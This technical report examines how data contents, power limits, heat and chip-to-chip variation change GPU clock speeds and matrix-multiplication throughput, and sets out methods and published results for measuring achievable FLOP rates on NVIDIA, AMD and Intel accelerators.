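*Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* presents a 2024 test by Horace He, an engineer who publishes code as Chillee. Anyone with a GPU can repeat it. The test multiplies 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in BF16 with six kinds of contents, including normally distributed random numbers, all twos and all zeros. It runs all six kinds ten times in shuffled order and reports the median speed for each, so a chip that warms up during the test does not favour one kind. A second script, written for the H100, lowers the power limit from 500 to 150 watts in steps of 50. At each limit it looks for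 the clock speed at which the multiplication becomes more than 10% slower.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse varied the contents of matrices on an A100 card with a 300-watt limit. Power changed by up to 38%, but run times stayed the same to within about a microsecond. This is consistent with the behaviour described above, because the card had power to spare and the clock did not need to fall. They had chosen 2,048 × 2,048 matrices as the largest power-of-two size that did not keep pushing the GPU into its power limit. They repeated some of the experiments on an H100, a V100 and an older workstation card, and the trends were similar on the three data-centre GPUs.

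Power draw in their tests also depended on the data. Spreading random numbers more widely around zero made little difference, but power fell when the values came from a small set, had many bits in common, or were sorted. FP16 on the tensor cores drew more power than any other format they tried, and it was the usual format for AI work at the time.

The data a chip processes can change its power draw and, once it reaches its power limit, its clock speed. In *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* (2025), Ujeniya tested three GPUs at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) on matrices filled with random numbers, an increasing sequence or one constant. The A100 ran all three at its full 1,410 MHz and close to its peak computing speed, and only the power differed. The A40 drew its 300-watt limit on all three, but its clock speed varied, so the constant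 ran fastest and the random numbers slowest. The H100, limited to 500 watts instead of the usual 700, also slowed down most on random numbers.

Ujeniya found that memory traffic could not explain the A40 result, because the random numbers caused the least traffic from main memory and the chip still ran slowest on them.

| Test | Chip | Did power limit the clock? | Effect on power | Effect on speed |
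|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalachandra and colleagues | A100, 400 W | Barely, with random numbers | 239 to 398 W | 4% slower |
| Bhalachandra and colleagues | AMD EPYC CPU, 280 W | No | 158 to 188 W | None |
| Gregersen and colleagues | A100 card, 300 W | No, by design | Up to 38% | None |
| Ujeniya | A100, 400 W | No | Random numbers drew the most | None |
| Ujeniya | A40, 300 W | Yes | None (300 W throughout) | Random numbers slowest |
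| H100 PCIe forum thread | H100 card, 350 W | Yes, with ordinary data | 350 W with ordinary data | About 400 against over 700 TFLOP/s |

The equation accounts for all six rows. While the chip has power to spare, the clock stays at its maximum and less switching reduces the power. Once the chip is at its limit, the power stays the same and less switching allows a higher clock. Cutting switching by 40% would raise the clock by about 19% under the cube-root rule, and by up to 67% if the voltage is stuck at its floor. The A100 is almost exactly at the boundary between these two cases, since 64-bit multiplication of random numbers takes it to about 400 watts. That is probably why one group saw a 4% slowdown on it and another saw none.

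The weights and intermediate results of a trained model resemble random numbers much more than constants, so random data is the right choice for estimating real speed. A benchmark on matrices of zeros can produce a clock speed that the chip will never hold in training.

### Newer evidence from the B300

The Allen Institute for AI met the same problem on Blackwell Ultra chips in 2026, while comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs in its training software, Olmo-core. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, one method seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster, but the two versions used different weights: one set was properly initialized, and the other was whatever was already in memory. The advantage disappeared when both versions used the same weights.

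They then timed two kinds of BF16 multiplication on a single B300 and changed nothing but the weights. One was a single large (dense) multiplication. The other was a grouped multiplication, which does several separate ones in one call and is the kind that mixture-of-experts models use. Both need 35.2 trillion FLOP, so the times convert directly into speeds:

| Weights | Dense | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
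| Normally distributed random numbers | 1,423 TFLOP/s | 1,133 TFLOP/s |
| Random signs, all the same size | 1,456 TFLOP/s | 1,354 TFLOP/s |
| One constant | 1,445 TFLOP/s | 1,707 TFLOP/s |
| All zeros | 1,811 TFLOP/s | 1,862 TFLOP/s |

The dense multiplication took 21% less time with zeros than with random numbers. The grouped multiplication took 16% less time with random signs than with random numbers, 34% less with a constant and 39% less with zeros.

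The developers do not claim to know why. They ran the tests once, in a fixed order, and did not record the clock, power or temperature. Each timed call lasted between 19 and 32 milliseconds, and they cannot tell whether the chip had reached its power limit by then. They think bit flips are a plausible cause, but bit flips alone do not obviously explain why constant weights sped up the grouped multiplication a great deal and the dense one hardly at all. They found no evidence that the chip compressed the data, and they do not interpret the result as the hardware skipping zeros. They warn against treating the percentages as a general rule for Blackwell chips, and advise using identical weights in any comparison.

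In a separate stress test that recorded the clock, the developers ran very large grouped multiplications on four B300s, running each size for eight seconds before measuring it. As the groups grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 rows, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and the median speed from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s. The power cap was active in 99.3% of the samples, the boards were close to their 1.1-kilowatt limit, and there was no sign of overheating. Speed divided by clock stayed between 1.16 and 1.19 TFLOP/s per MHz.

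That ratio amounts to about 1.2 million FLOP per cycle. The B300's maximum is 1.21 million if it has 148 active blocks, as the GB200's GPU does, or 1.31 million if it has all 160. In either case, the chip used nearly nine-tenths or more of its matrix units' capacity on every cycle, so most of the shortfall from its rated speed came from a lower clock. This test varied the size of the matrices but not their contents, so it does not show what caused the timing differences in the first test. The developers note that the largest matrices are far bigger than any in their real training runs, and they do not know why those sizes use more power per cycle.

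### What a lower power limit costs in training

Some operators lower the power limit to save electricity or to fit more chips into a building with a fixed power supply. Estimating the effective compute of their clusters requires the clock speed at that lower limit and, for a whole training job, the share of the work that depends on clock speed.

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, ran 131 training jobs on H200s with power limits between 200 and 700 watts. The jobs trained and fine-tuned four open language models, two of them mixture-of-experts models, on 8 to 32 GPUs. For each limit, the researchers divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost, compared with the same job at 700 watts, and averaged the results. A score of 2 means that speed fell by half the percentage that power did.

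| Type of job | Median score | Approximate speed lost for a 20% power saving |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models, training and fine-tuning | 1.27 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts, training from scratch | 1.43 | 14% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 10% |

The last column is 20% divided by the score. It is only a guide, because the score is an average over mild and severe limits. Individual jobs scored from 1.10 to 2.67, and there were too few of them to distinguish the middle group statistically from the other two.

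The memory clock stays the same when the compute clock falls, so a job that spends much of its time waiting for memory slows down less than others. The mixture-of-experts jobs used memory more heavily and were therefore less sensitive to the compute clock. Memory activity predicted the score fairly well across all the jobs, but it did not help distinguish one dense model from another.

Dense training did worse than the cube-root rule suggests. A chip following the rule exactly, with 100 watts of fixed power, would score about 2.0 on the same limits, but Colangelo and colleagues measured 1.27, most likely because voltage cannot fall as far as the rule assumes, especially at 200 and 300 watts. For dense training under a tight limit, it is safer to assume that speed falls nearly as fast as power.

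These figures come from runs of only about 30 minutes each, and the power figure covers only the GPUs. The speeds are averages of the fastest tenth of the samples, to leave out pauses for saving and evaluation. In a smaller set of 34 runs on H100s, most scores were within a few percent of the H200's, and the jobs ranked in nearly the same order.

Older reports look more favourable. Zhao, Samsi and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI*, cite a test in which training the language model BERT under a limit of 150 watts, 60% of the GPU's peak power, took 8.5% longer and used 12.5% less energy. Since energy is power times time, average power fell by only about 19%. The job had evidently been drawing less than the full 250 watts, so part of the 40% cut removed power it was not using. They also applied a 60% limit to GPUs at their own MIT computing centre and reported minimal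 impact on jobs. But the average job in their data drew only 70 watts, so most jobs there would never have reached the limit.

Lenovo Press (2023) tested the H100 card on scientific programs instead of training. Lowering the power limit from 350 to 200 watts, a cut of 43%, slowed the four most sensitive programs by 18% to 32%. The cube-root rule predicts a 17% slowdown if all the power is dynamic, so it again gave the optimistic end of the range.

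When a building's power supply is fixed, running each chip more slowly can increase total performance. Suppose that each 1,200-watt GPU needs another 300 watts for networking, cooling and the rest of its server. Lowering the GPU's limit to 1,000 watts reduces the total from 1,500 to 1,300 watts, so the same supply can run 15% more GPUs. The cluster is faster overall if each GPU loses less than 13% of its speed. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports simulations of large-model pre-training in which performance per watt was highest at about 1,000 watts per GPU, below the maximum of 1,200. An analyst who knows only the building's power and the chip's spec sheet could therefore underestimate the number of GPUs and overestimate the speed of each one.

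### Power profiles from the manufacturer

*Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025) introduced NVIDIA's ready-made power profiles with the B200, a Blackwell GPU with a 1,000-watt limit. The user picks a profile for the type of work, and the software adjusts several power settings at once, not just the clock. NVIDIA reports that the profiles save up to 15% of energy while keeping more than 97% of the original performance on important applications, and that they raise total output by up to 13% in a facility with a fixed power supply. NVIDIA's *Workload Power Profile Solution (WPPS) Introduction* describes a power-saving mode, Max-Q, and a mode that aims for the most performance, Max-P.

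For the B200, NVIDIA compared the training profile with lowering the compute clock. Both saved 5% of the data centre's power, but lowering the clock reduced performance by 10% and the training profile by 1%. The profile does better because it saves power in parts of the system that have little effect on arithmetic-heavy work.

These are the manufacturer's figures for its own feature, and the comparison somewhat favours that feature. A 10% lower clock should cut dynamic power by up to 27% if the voltage can fall too, so a 5% saving is a poor result for the simpler method, even allowing for the data centre's non-GPU equipment. The profiles also matter because two clusters of the same GPU can run at different clocks if one uses a Max-Q profile, and an estimator can't tell this from the chip's name or rating.

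### Measuring or estimating the clock

With access to the chip, finding the clock takes a few minutes:

1. Check the power limit in force, and compare it with the maximum for the board.
2. Multiply large BF16 matrices of normally distributed random numbers without a pause. Allow at least ten seconds before recording anything, because the first few calls may run at a higher clock.
3. Record the clock, the power and the reason for any slowdown several times a second, and take the average clock.
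4. Multiply it by the chip's FLOP per cycle to get the peak at that clock.

If power draw is at the limit and nvidia-smi lists the power cap as the reason for the reduced clock, the average clock is the one the chip can hold for this kind of work. If both power and clock are low, the cause is something else, such as heat or a clock that an administrator has locked. Training alternates between heavy and light operations, so its power draw comes in bursts and its average clock can be higher than in this test.

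Without the chip, the best substitute is a measurement from the same product at the same limit.

| Chip and limit | Clock behind the BF16 rating | Clock under heavy multiplication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 700 W | 1,830 MHz | 1,352 MHz | 74% |
| H100 PCIe, 350 W | about 1,620 MHz | about 1,000 MHz | 62% |
| B300, 1,100 W | 1,720 to 1,860 MHz | 960 to 1,174 MHz | 52% to 68% |

The ratings of the last two chips do not include a tensor-core clock, so the second column gives one calculated from the peak performance and the number of blocks. The B300's range includes results from the very large multiplications in the stress test, and the upper end of the range is closer to normal use.

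If nobody has measured the chip at the power limit in question, the two scaling rules give a range for its clock speed. Suppose a cluster runs its H100 SXM modules at 500 watts. Setting aside 100 watts leaves 400 for dynamic power, two-thirds of the 600 available at 700 watts. Proportional scaling from 1,352 MHz gives about 900 MHz, and cube-root scaling gives about 1,180. At 540,672 FLOP per cycle, the peak at the held clock is between 487 and 639 TFLOP/s. Ujeniya and colleagues found that their chips were about 21% faster at 700 watts than at 500, which narrows the range. Dividing 1,352 by 1.21 gives about 1,120 MHz and a peak of roughly 600 TFLOP/s, or 61% of the spec-sheet figure.

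## Checking for heat and for differences between chips

A clock speed measured on one chip may be wrong for the chip beside it. Two H100s with the same 700-watt limit can hold different clocks because one sits in warmer air or because their silicon differs slightly from manufacturing. Neither effect appears on a spec sheet. Both reduce performance more in a cluster than in a single server, because chips that train a model together have to wait for the slowest of them.

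### What heat does to the clock

As a chip gets hotter, its leakage rises and leaves fewer watts for arithmetic, so the clock gradually falls. nvidia-smi lists the power cap as the reason for this slowdown, even though heat is the underlying cause. Above a set temperature, thermal throttling begins, and the firmware cuts the clock to cool the chip even if its power draw is well below the limit.

Jia, Maggioni and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking*, recorded both stages on the T4, a small inference card with a 70-watt limit. They set the clock to 1,590 MHz and multiplied matrices continuously. The card held that speed for only a few seconds. As the card warmed, the power limit gradually lowered its clock, which then dropped sharply at 85 °C, the card's maximum operating temperature. Full-size cards of the time, including the V100, held their clock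 speeds in a similar test. The T4's server was not on NVIDIA's list of approved models for the card, so poor cooling may have caused the final drop sooner than usual.

A GPU has several temperature limits. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) gives three for the V100's processor: a maximum operating temperature of 83 °C, an emergency slowdown at 87 °C and a shutdown at 90 °C. The V100's memory has a separate limit of 85 °C. AMD's MI60, a GPU of similar age, slows down at 100 °C and shuts down at 105 °C. Because the limits vary this much between models, it is best to read them from the chip itself. The temperature query in nvidia-smi prints them, and on recent data-centre GPUs it also shows how many degrees remain before the limit.

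Thermal throttling also occurs in today's largest data centres. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik et al., 2025), a study by Meta and Harvard, logged the reasons for throttling while a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. Software thermal limits accounted for 76% of the clock changes. An engineer who sees a low clock should therefore check the temperature before blaming the power limit.

### How long a test must run

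A chip takes time to reach its final temperature, so a short test can measure a speed the chip can't sustain. Phones show this clearly because they have no fan. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained a language model on an iPhone 17 Pro in runs of about two to seven hours. The phone started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed was within 5% of its final level after 32 to 38 minutes. A one-minute benchmark would have overstated the speed of the whole run by nearly a factor of two.

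The phone recovered 95% of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping, but every schedule with rests completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training. A one-second pause after each step cut this rate by 8% to 9%, and a three-second pause cut it by 21% to 22%. This is probably because the phone was already giving off as much heat as its case allowed, and running faster after a rest requires a higher voltage, which uses more energy per operation.

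Warm-up time depends on the heat capacity and thermal resistance of the chip and its cooling hardware. Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm them by one degree, and thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter they become for each watt they shed. Multiplying the two gives a time constant, and after three time constants the temperature has risen 95% of the way to its final value.

Suppose a 200-gram phone has a heat capacity of 180 joules per degree and settles at 20 degrees above room temperature while giving off 4.3 watts. Its thermal resistance is 4.7 degrees per watt, so its time constant is about 14 minutes and warm-up takes about 42 minutes, close to what Geyko and colleagues measured. Suppose also that an air-cooled H100 has a heatsink with a capacity of 1,000 joules per degree and settles at 45 degrees above the incoming air at 700 watts. Its thermal resistance is only 0.064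 degrees per watt because fans keep moving the heat away, so its time constant is about one minute and warm-up takes about three minutes.

Servers also lose less speed to heat than phones do. Their designers size the cooling for the chip's full power draw, so a working server should settle below the thermal limit, while a phone is throttled for nearly all of a long run. But the air or water entering a server can keep warming for much longer than three minutes as the machines around it start up. The temperature therefore takes far longer to settle than the power-control loop, which needs only ten seconds. Ten minutes of steady load is a sensible minimum, and the tester should continue if the temperature is still rising at the end.

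### Air and liquid cooling

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by air and the other by coolant pumped through plates attached to the chips. In a two-hour stress test of 64-bit arithmetic, the air-cooled GPUs ran at 54 to 72 °C and averaged 46 TFLOP/s each. The liquid-cooled GPUs ran at 41 to 50 °C and averaged 54 TFLOP/s each, 17% more.

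The liquid-cooled GPUs were only 0.1% to 1.0% faster at fine-tuning five language models on the same servers. They drew about 440 to 470 watts each, far below their limit, so the clock speed was unlikely to fall on either server.

The fine-tuning runs also give a rough measure of leakage, because each air-cooled GPU drew about 20 watts more at nearly the same speed. If a chip at its 700-watt limit uses 100 watts for memory and leakage, another 20 watts of leakage cuts its dynamic power from 600 watts to 580. The clock speed then falls by between 1% (if dynamic power rises with the cube of clock speed) and 3% (if it rises in proportion to clock speed).

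That is much less than the 17% in the stress test. Latif and colleagues infer from their results that the cooler chips ran at a higher clock speed, but they did not measure it. The two servers also had different processors, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Liquid cooling will probably raise speed by a few per cent on chips at their power limit, and by more only where air cooling fails to keep chips below their thermal limit.

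Liquid cooling has a larger effect on how many chips a building can power. In the training runs, the air-cooled server drew an average of 6.2 kilowatts and the liquid-cooled one drew 5.2. Fans accounted for most of the difference. An analyst who infers the number of chips from a site's electricity supply therefore needs to know how the site cools them.

### Hot and cool positions in one server

Some GPUs in an air-cooled server receive warmer air than others. For the Georgia Tech study *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 30 to 175 billion parameters on three clusters: 32 H200s, 64 H100s and 16 of AMD's MI250 packages, each of which works as two GPUs. In the NVIDIA servers, air flows from front to back, so the front GPUs warm the air before it reaches the rear ones.

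On the H200 cluster, the rear GPUs were up to 27% hotter than the front ones. A 27% gap would put a rear GPU at about 76 °C when the front one is at 60 °C. The gap lasted throughout training, and the hotter GPUs throttled more often and delayed the others. The two halves of a single MI250 package differed by 5 to 10 °C.

Go and colleagues scaled their clock measurements separately for each run, from 0 for the GPU that throttled least to 1 for the one that throttled most, so the measurements show which positions were slow but not how many megahertz they lost. Their attempted remedy gives a better idea of how much throttling affects training. They split the model's layers into consecutive stages, grouped hot GPUs together and cool GPUs together, and assigned the early, heavier stages to the cool groups. Training efficiency rose by up to 2%.

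They then moved some layers from the hot groups to the cool ones. This improved efficiency by 4% for a 70-billion-parameter model, split into groups of 19 and 21 layers. The 175-billion-parameter model had fewer layers per stage, so the nearest split was 11 and 13. The temperature gap narrowed by 17%, but efficiency fell by 7% because the cool GPUs now had too much work. In a healthy server, uneven heat seems to reduce efficiency by a few per cent, and a badly balanced remedy can reduce it further.

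### Why identical chips run at different speeds

Chips of the same model differ in speed even at the same temperature. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing variations change each chip's leakage and the clock it can reach, and that the firmware turns these into speed differences when it sets the clock. A chip that leaks more or needs a higher voltage reaches its power limit at a lower clock.

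Sinha and colleagues measured differences between chips in five large clusters of V100, MI60 and Quadro RTX 5000 GPUs. They tested more than 90% of the GPUs in each cluster and collected over 18,800 hours of data. They defined variation as the gap between the fastest and slowest GPUs in a cluster, excluding outliers, divided by the median. Performance varied by 8% on average and by 22% in the worst case, which was training an image-recognition model. In matrix multiplication, some outliers were 1.5 times slower than the median.

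Two water-cooled V100s at Sandia National Laboratories ran at different speeds even though both averaged 44 °C and drew close to their 300-watt limit. One had a median clock of 1,327 MHz and the other 1,440 MHz, and the slower chip took 8% longer to do the same multiplication.

Better cooling did not remove the performance differences between chips. Summit, a water-cooled supercomputer with 27,648 V100s, kept its GPUs between 40 and 62 °C, a much narrower range than on an air-cooled cluster with the same chips. Performance still varied by 8% on Summit, compared with 9% on the air-cooled cluster. On a small test cluster, lowering the power limit from 300 to 150 watts increased the variation from 9% to 18%, so an operator who lowers the limit to save electricity may also get less uniform performance.

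The type of work matters as well. Two programs limited by memory speed varied by only about 1%.

Later studies of other chips also found lasting differences between chips. *GEM* (2026) tracked how long Amazon's Trainium, AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's L40 took to generate each token. Even within one server, the same chips remained the fastest and slowest, and the gap between them grew as they served more requests at once and drew more power. Golden and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's GPUs, from the V100 to the H200, and found differences of 1.6% to 14% between GPUs, depending on the test.

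Golden and colleagues also found that average clock speeds ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 H100s at 100% utilization. Much of that range probably comes from differences in workload, because a GPU can show 100% utilization even when doing very light work.

One GPU's speed can also vary from moment to moment. *PACER* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the lasting differences between GPUs and notes that earlier surveys found very little of it, but Golden and colleagues measured 1% to 6.5% across 1,000 repetitions on a typical GPU.

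### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

In large-model training, each chip usually does its share of a step and then waits for all the others to finish. If four chips take 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.10 seconds, their average is 1.03 seconds, but the step takes 1.10, and the chips are idle for about 6% of their combined time. Sinha and colleagues saw this effect when they trained the image model. They measured a variation of 14% with one GPU at a time and 22% with four working together.

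The loss grows with the number of chips, because a larger group is more likely to include a very slow one. The survey's results allow a rough calculation. If ordinary run times follow a bell curve, an 8% spread as Sinha and colleagues define it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%. The calculation also includes outliers that take 50% longer, and their share, one chip in 1,000, is assumed for illustration.

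| Chips in the job | Expected delay from the slowest ordinary chip | Chance of at least one outlier | Average extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 64 | 3.5% | 6% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 4.9% | 64% | 34% |
| 16,384 | 6.0% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The last column combines the other two. For 64 chips, a 6.2% chance of a 50% delay and a 93.8% chance of a 3.5% delay average 6.4%. Ordinary variation causes little delay even at 16,384 chips, because when chip speeds follow a bell curve, the gap between the slowest chip and the average grows only slowly with the number of chips. Rare, very slow chips cause most of the delay, so finding and replacing them reduces it far more than narrowing the ordinary spread would.

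Real jobs lose less than the table suggests if the operator screens out slow chips or gives them less critical work. Golden and colleagues modelled a training job in which one H100 ran at 1,200 MHz and the rest ran normally. The job's 95th-percentile step time rose by 6.9% to 18.3%, depending on which stage of the model the slow GPU handled. When they lowered the clocks of real GPUs to 1,200 MHz, the stages ranked in the same order by how much they slowed the job.

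An estimate scaled up from a single-chip test should allow for this waiting. A utilization figure measured across the whole cluster already includes it, so subtracting it would count the loss twice.

### Diagnosing a slow chip

Temperature alone is a poor guide to speed. On Sandia's water-cooled cluster, Sinha and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (0.04), while the correlation between clock speed and run time was −0.98. Temperature is useful only when logged with the clock, power and throttle reason, and the log should include the memory temperature if the GPU reports it. The patterns below use nvidia-smi's names for the throttle reasons.

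| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock low but steady, power at the limit, "SW Power Cap" | Ordinary power throttling | Use the average clock in the estimate |
| Clock drifting down as temperature rises, power at the limit | Leakage increasing during warm-up | Keep the test running until both are steady |
| Clock falling sharply, power below the limit, "SW Thermal Slowdown" | Processor or memory at its temperature limit | Check fans, pumps, airflow and the temperature of the incoming air or water |
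| Clock at half its normal level or less, "HW Thermal Slowdown" or "HW Power Brake" | Emergency protection against heat or a power-supply fault | Take the server out of use and repair it |
| Clock below that of other GPUs at the same temperature and power, "SW Power Cap" | Manufacturing differences | Keep the chip, but give it less demanding work |
| Clock low, temperature and power low, "Applications Clocks Setting" | A clock that an administrator has set | Check the configuration |
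| Clock high, power low, no throttling | The chip is waiting for data or for other chips | Look for the delay elsewhere |

During the Georgia Tech study, a power failure in one server made its GPUs run more than four times slower and held up the whole training job. Other faults are harder to recognize. Two slow GPUs in a cluster cooled with mineral oil ran 16 °C cooler than the median and drew 59 watts less, which looks like a light workload rather than a cooling problem. Sinha and colleagues reported them to the cluster's operators, who flagged the pump that stirs the oil in the GPUs' cabinet for investigation.

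An operator can find slow chips in a cluster by running the same multiplication, with the same random numbers, on every GPU and comparing each GPU's speed with the median. Chips that are slow again when the test is repeated on another day probably have a lasting problem, since eight of the ten slowest GPUs in one cluster's multiplication test were also outliers when training the image model.

A chip that is slow but not faulty can still be useful. *PAL* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that gives the fastest GPUs to the jobs most sensitive to clock speed and leaves slower ones for memory-bound work, while keeping each job's GPUs close together. On a 64-GPU cluster, it cut average job completion time by 24% compared with a scheduler that treated all the GPUs as equal.

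## Measuring the best matrix-multiplication rate

A chip's matrix units do not do useful work in every clock cycle. They may have to wait for data from memory, or run short of work near the edge of a matrix. Timing a real multiplication measures the combined effect of a low clock and these idle cycles. On the accelerators tested in BF16, the best rate ranges from 51% to 97% of the dense peak.

### How to run the test

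The test needs one accelerator, the manufacturer's matrix library and a short script.

1. Choose the number format, and compare the result only with the dense peak for that format. Record the library and its version too, because they can change the answer a great deal. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) found that FP4 multiplications on a B300 reached less than a third of the FP4 peak with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing custom matrix code. With a recent version of cuBLASLt, NVIDIA's ready-made library, they reached 48% to 52%.
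2. Fill the matrices with normally distributed random numbers. Zeros flip fewer bits, so the chip can hold a higher clock. One programmer's MI300X multiplied zeros in FP16 at about 650 TFLOP/s and lost 20% of that speed on random numbers.
3. Warm the chip up. The first calls run on a cool chip, and they include one-time costs such as reserving memory and choosing a kernel (the small program that runs on the GPU).
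4. Try many shapes, including those of the model in question. A shape that suits one chip or library can be slow on another.
5. Time many repetitions and take the median. A GPU works asynchronously, so the script must wait until the GPU has finished before it stops the timer. Otherwise it measures only how long the processor took to queue the work. The fastest single call is a poor choice, because it may have run during a brief spell at a high clock.
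6. Log the clock and power throughout the run. Without them, nobody can tell afterwards whether a low result came from the power limit or from the software.
7. Divide 2MNK by the time for one call.

Jain reports in *Optimizing GEMMs using tcgen05* that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a B300 at 1,735 TFLOP/s. Each multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or 137.4 billion, FLOP, so a call lasted about 79 microseconds. A timing error of 8 microseconds would change the result by 10%, so the script should time a long run of calls and divide the total time by the number of calls. *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) uses GPU timestamps instead of the CPU's clock and repeats each matrix instruction 500 times per launch.

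### Shapes and caches

Larger matrices usually give a higher multiplication rate because their arithmetic intensity is higher, but only up to a certain size. Ujeniya and colleagues used 32,768 × 32,768 matrices for their 64-bit tests because larger ones made the H100's matrix units increasingly dependent on memory speed.

A small change in matrix size can affect the measured rate more than a large one. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) multiplied square 64-bit matrices on NVIDIA's GH200 and AMD's MI300A, which both combine a GPU with a CPU. The GH200 reached about 99% of its peak and the MI300A about 86%, but only when the matrix size was a power of two. Multiplying matrices one row and column larger or smaller was about 20 TFLOP/s slower on both, a loss of roughly 30% of the GH200's 64-bit peak of 67 TFLOP/s.

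That loss probably occurs because the library switches to a slower general-purpose kernel, or because the rows no longer line up with the units in which memory delivers data. The extra arithmetic is too small to cause it. If a chip works in blocks of 16, going from 8,192 to 8,193 rows rounds the work up to 8,208 rows, only 0.2% more in that dimension.

Cached inputs cause the opposite error, a result that is too high. Suppose a test repeatedly multiplies the same two 512 × 512 BF16 matrices on an H100. The arithmetic intensity is 512 ÷ 3, or 171 FLOP per byte, so reading the matrices from main memory would limit the speed to 572 TFLOP/s. But each matrix is only half a megabyte and stays in the chip's 50 MB cache after the first call. The test can therefore run faster than 572 TFLOP/s, while a model that reads new weights from main memory for each layer cannot. To prevent this, the script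 can rotate through several sets of matrices that together are many times the size of the cache.

A developer can also choose a model's dimensions to suit the hardware. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes first measuring matrix multiplication and memory speed on AMD GPUs, then looking for sizes and kernels that ran well.

### MAMF, MAF and TAF

The engineer Stas Bekman coined the term maximum achievable matmul FLOPS (MAMF) for the highest speed a chip can reach on any matrix multiplication with a given set of software. He publishes a script that searches for it by trying many combinations of M, N and K. The script runs each combination 50 times as a warm-up and 100 times for measurement, then ranks the shapes by average speed. An engineer who knows a chip's MAMF can tell how much room for improvement a slow training job has.

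The MAMF is an optimistic estimate of the rate an accelerator can sustain in a long run. The H100's best shape is 2,048 × 2,048 × 13,312, which takes 112 billion FLOP. At 794.5 TFLOP/s, the 100 measured calls take only 14 milliseconds in total. The chip is already warm because the script has tested other shapes, but the firmware may not have fully lowered the clock for this shape. The H100 must have averaged at least 1,469 MHz to reach 794.5 TFLOP/s, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured 1,352 MHz during longer multiplications of larger matrices.

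Picking the fastest of many shapes also overstates the rate slightly. If each measurement has a random error of 1% and a thousand shapes are equally fast, the best one will look about 3% faster than it is. Retesting the winner for a minute or more corrects both problems. On the B300, the MAMF is 1,769 TFLOP/s, but the Olmo-core developers measured 1,423 TFLOP/s, 20% less, for one large multiplication with random weights. The shapes also differed.

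AMD's max-achievable FLOPs (MAF) is nearly the same measurement as MAMF, but AMD published the median clock beside each result for the MI300X and MI325X in FP16, BF16 and FP8. Readers can therefore separate the effect of the clock from that of the software. Two posts from February 2025, listed on the author page of AMD's Ben Sander, explain the method, including the test conditions and the search for good matrix sizes. The drawback is that AMD tests its own chips under conditions it chose.

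AMD's newer measure, typical attained FLOPs (TAF), is a FLOP-weighted rate over a fixed set of multiplications, so a single unusually fast shape cannot determine the result. It estimates how fast a chip runs the kinds of multiplication that programs contain. AMD chose the set, so TAF suits a model whose shapes resemble those in it and may mislead for others.

"FLOP-weighted" could mean two calculations. Suppose a set contains one multiplication of 9 trillion FLOP that runs at 1,500 TFLOP/s and another of 1 trillion FLOP that runs at 500 TFLOP/s. Weighting the two speeds by their share of the FLOP gives 1,400 TFLOP/s. Dividing the total FLOP by the total time gives 10 trillion over 8 milliseconds, or 1,250 TFLOP/s. Only the second figure can be used to predict how long the whole set takes. A best-shape measure such as MAMF or MAF would report 1,500 TFLOP/s.

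All three measures cover only matrix multiplication, so a whole program runs even slower. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured up to 565 TFLOP/s in FP16 on the MI300A. A program that solves large systems of equations and does most of its arithmetic with the same kind of multiplication reached 61% of its library's best rate.

### Results by chip

Bekman's script supplies most of the public BF16 results. The shares below use the dense peaks calculated from each chip's units and clock.

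| Chip | Format | Best rate (TFLOP/s) | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 SXM | BF16 | 271 | 312 | 87% | Bekman |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM (H200 the same) | BF16 | 794.5 | 989 | 80% | Bekman |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | FP8 | 1,453 | 1,979 | 73% | Bekman |
| NVIDIA B200 | BF16 | 1,745 | 2,250 | 78% | Bekman |
| NVIDIA B300 | BF16 | 1,769 | 2,250 | 79% | Bekman |
| NVIDIA B300 | BF16 | 1,735 | 2,250 | 77% | Jain |
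| NVIDIA GB200 (per GPU) | BF16 | 1,822 | 2,500 | 73% | Bekman |
| AMD MI300X | BF16 | 668 | 1,307 | 51% | Bekman |
| AMD MI325X | BF16 | 785 | 1,307 | 60% | Bekman |
| AMD MI355X | BF16 | 1,565 | 2,517 | 62% | Bekman |
| AMD MI355X | FP16 | 1,489 | 2,517 | 59% | AMD |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | BF16 | 419 | 432 | 97% | Bekman |
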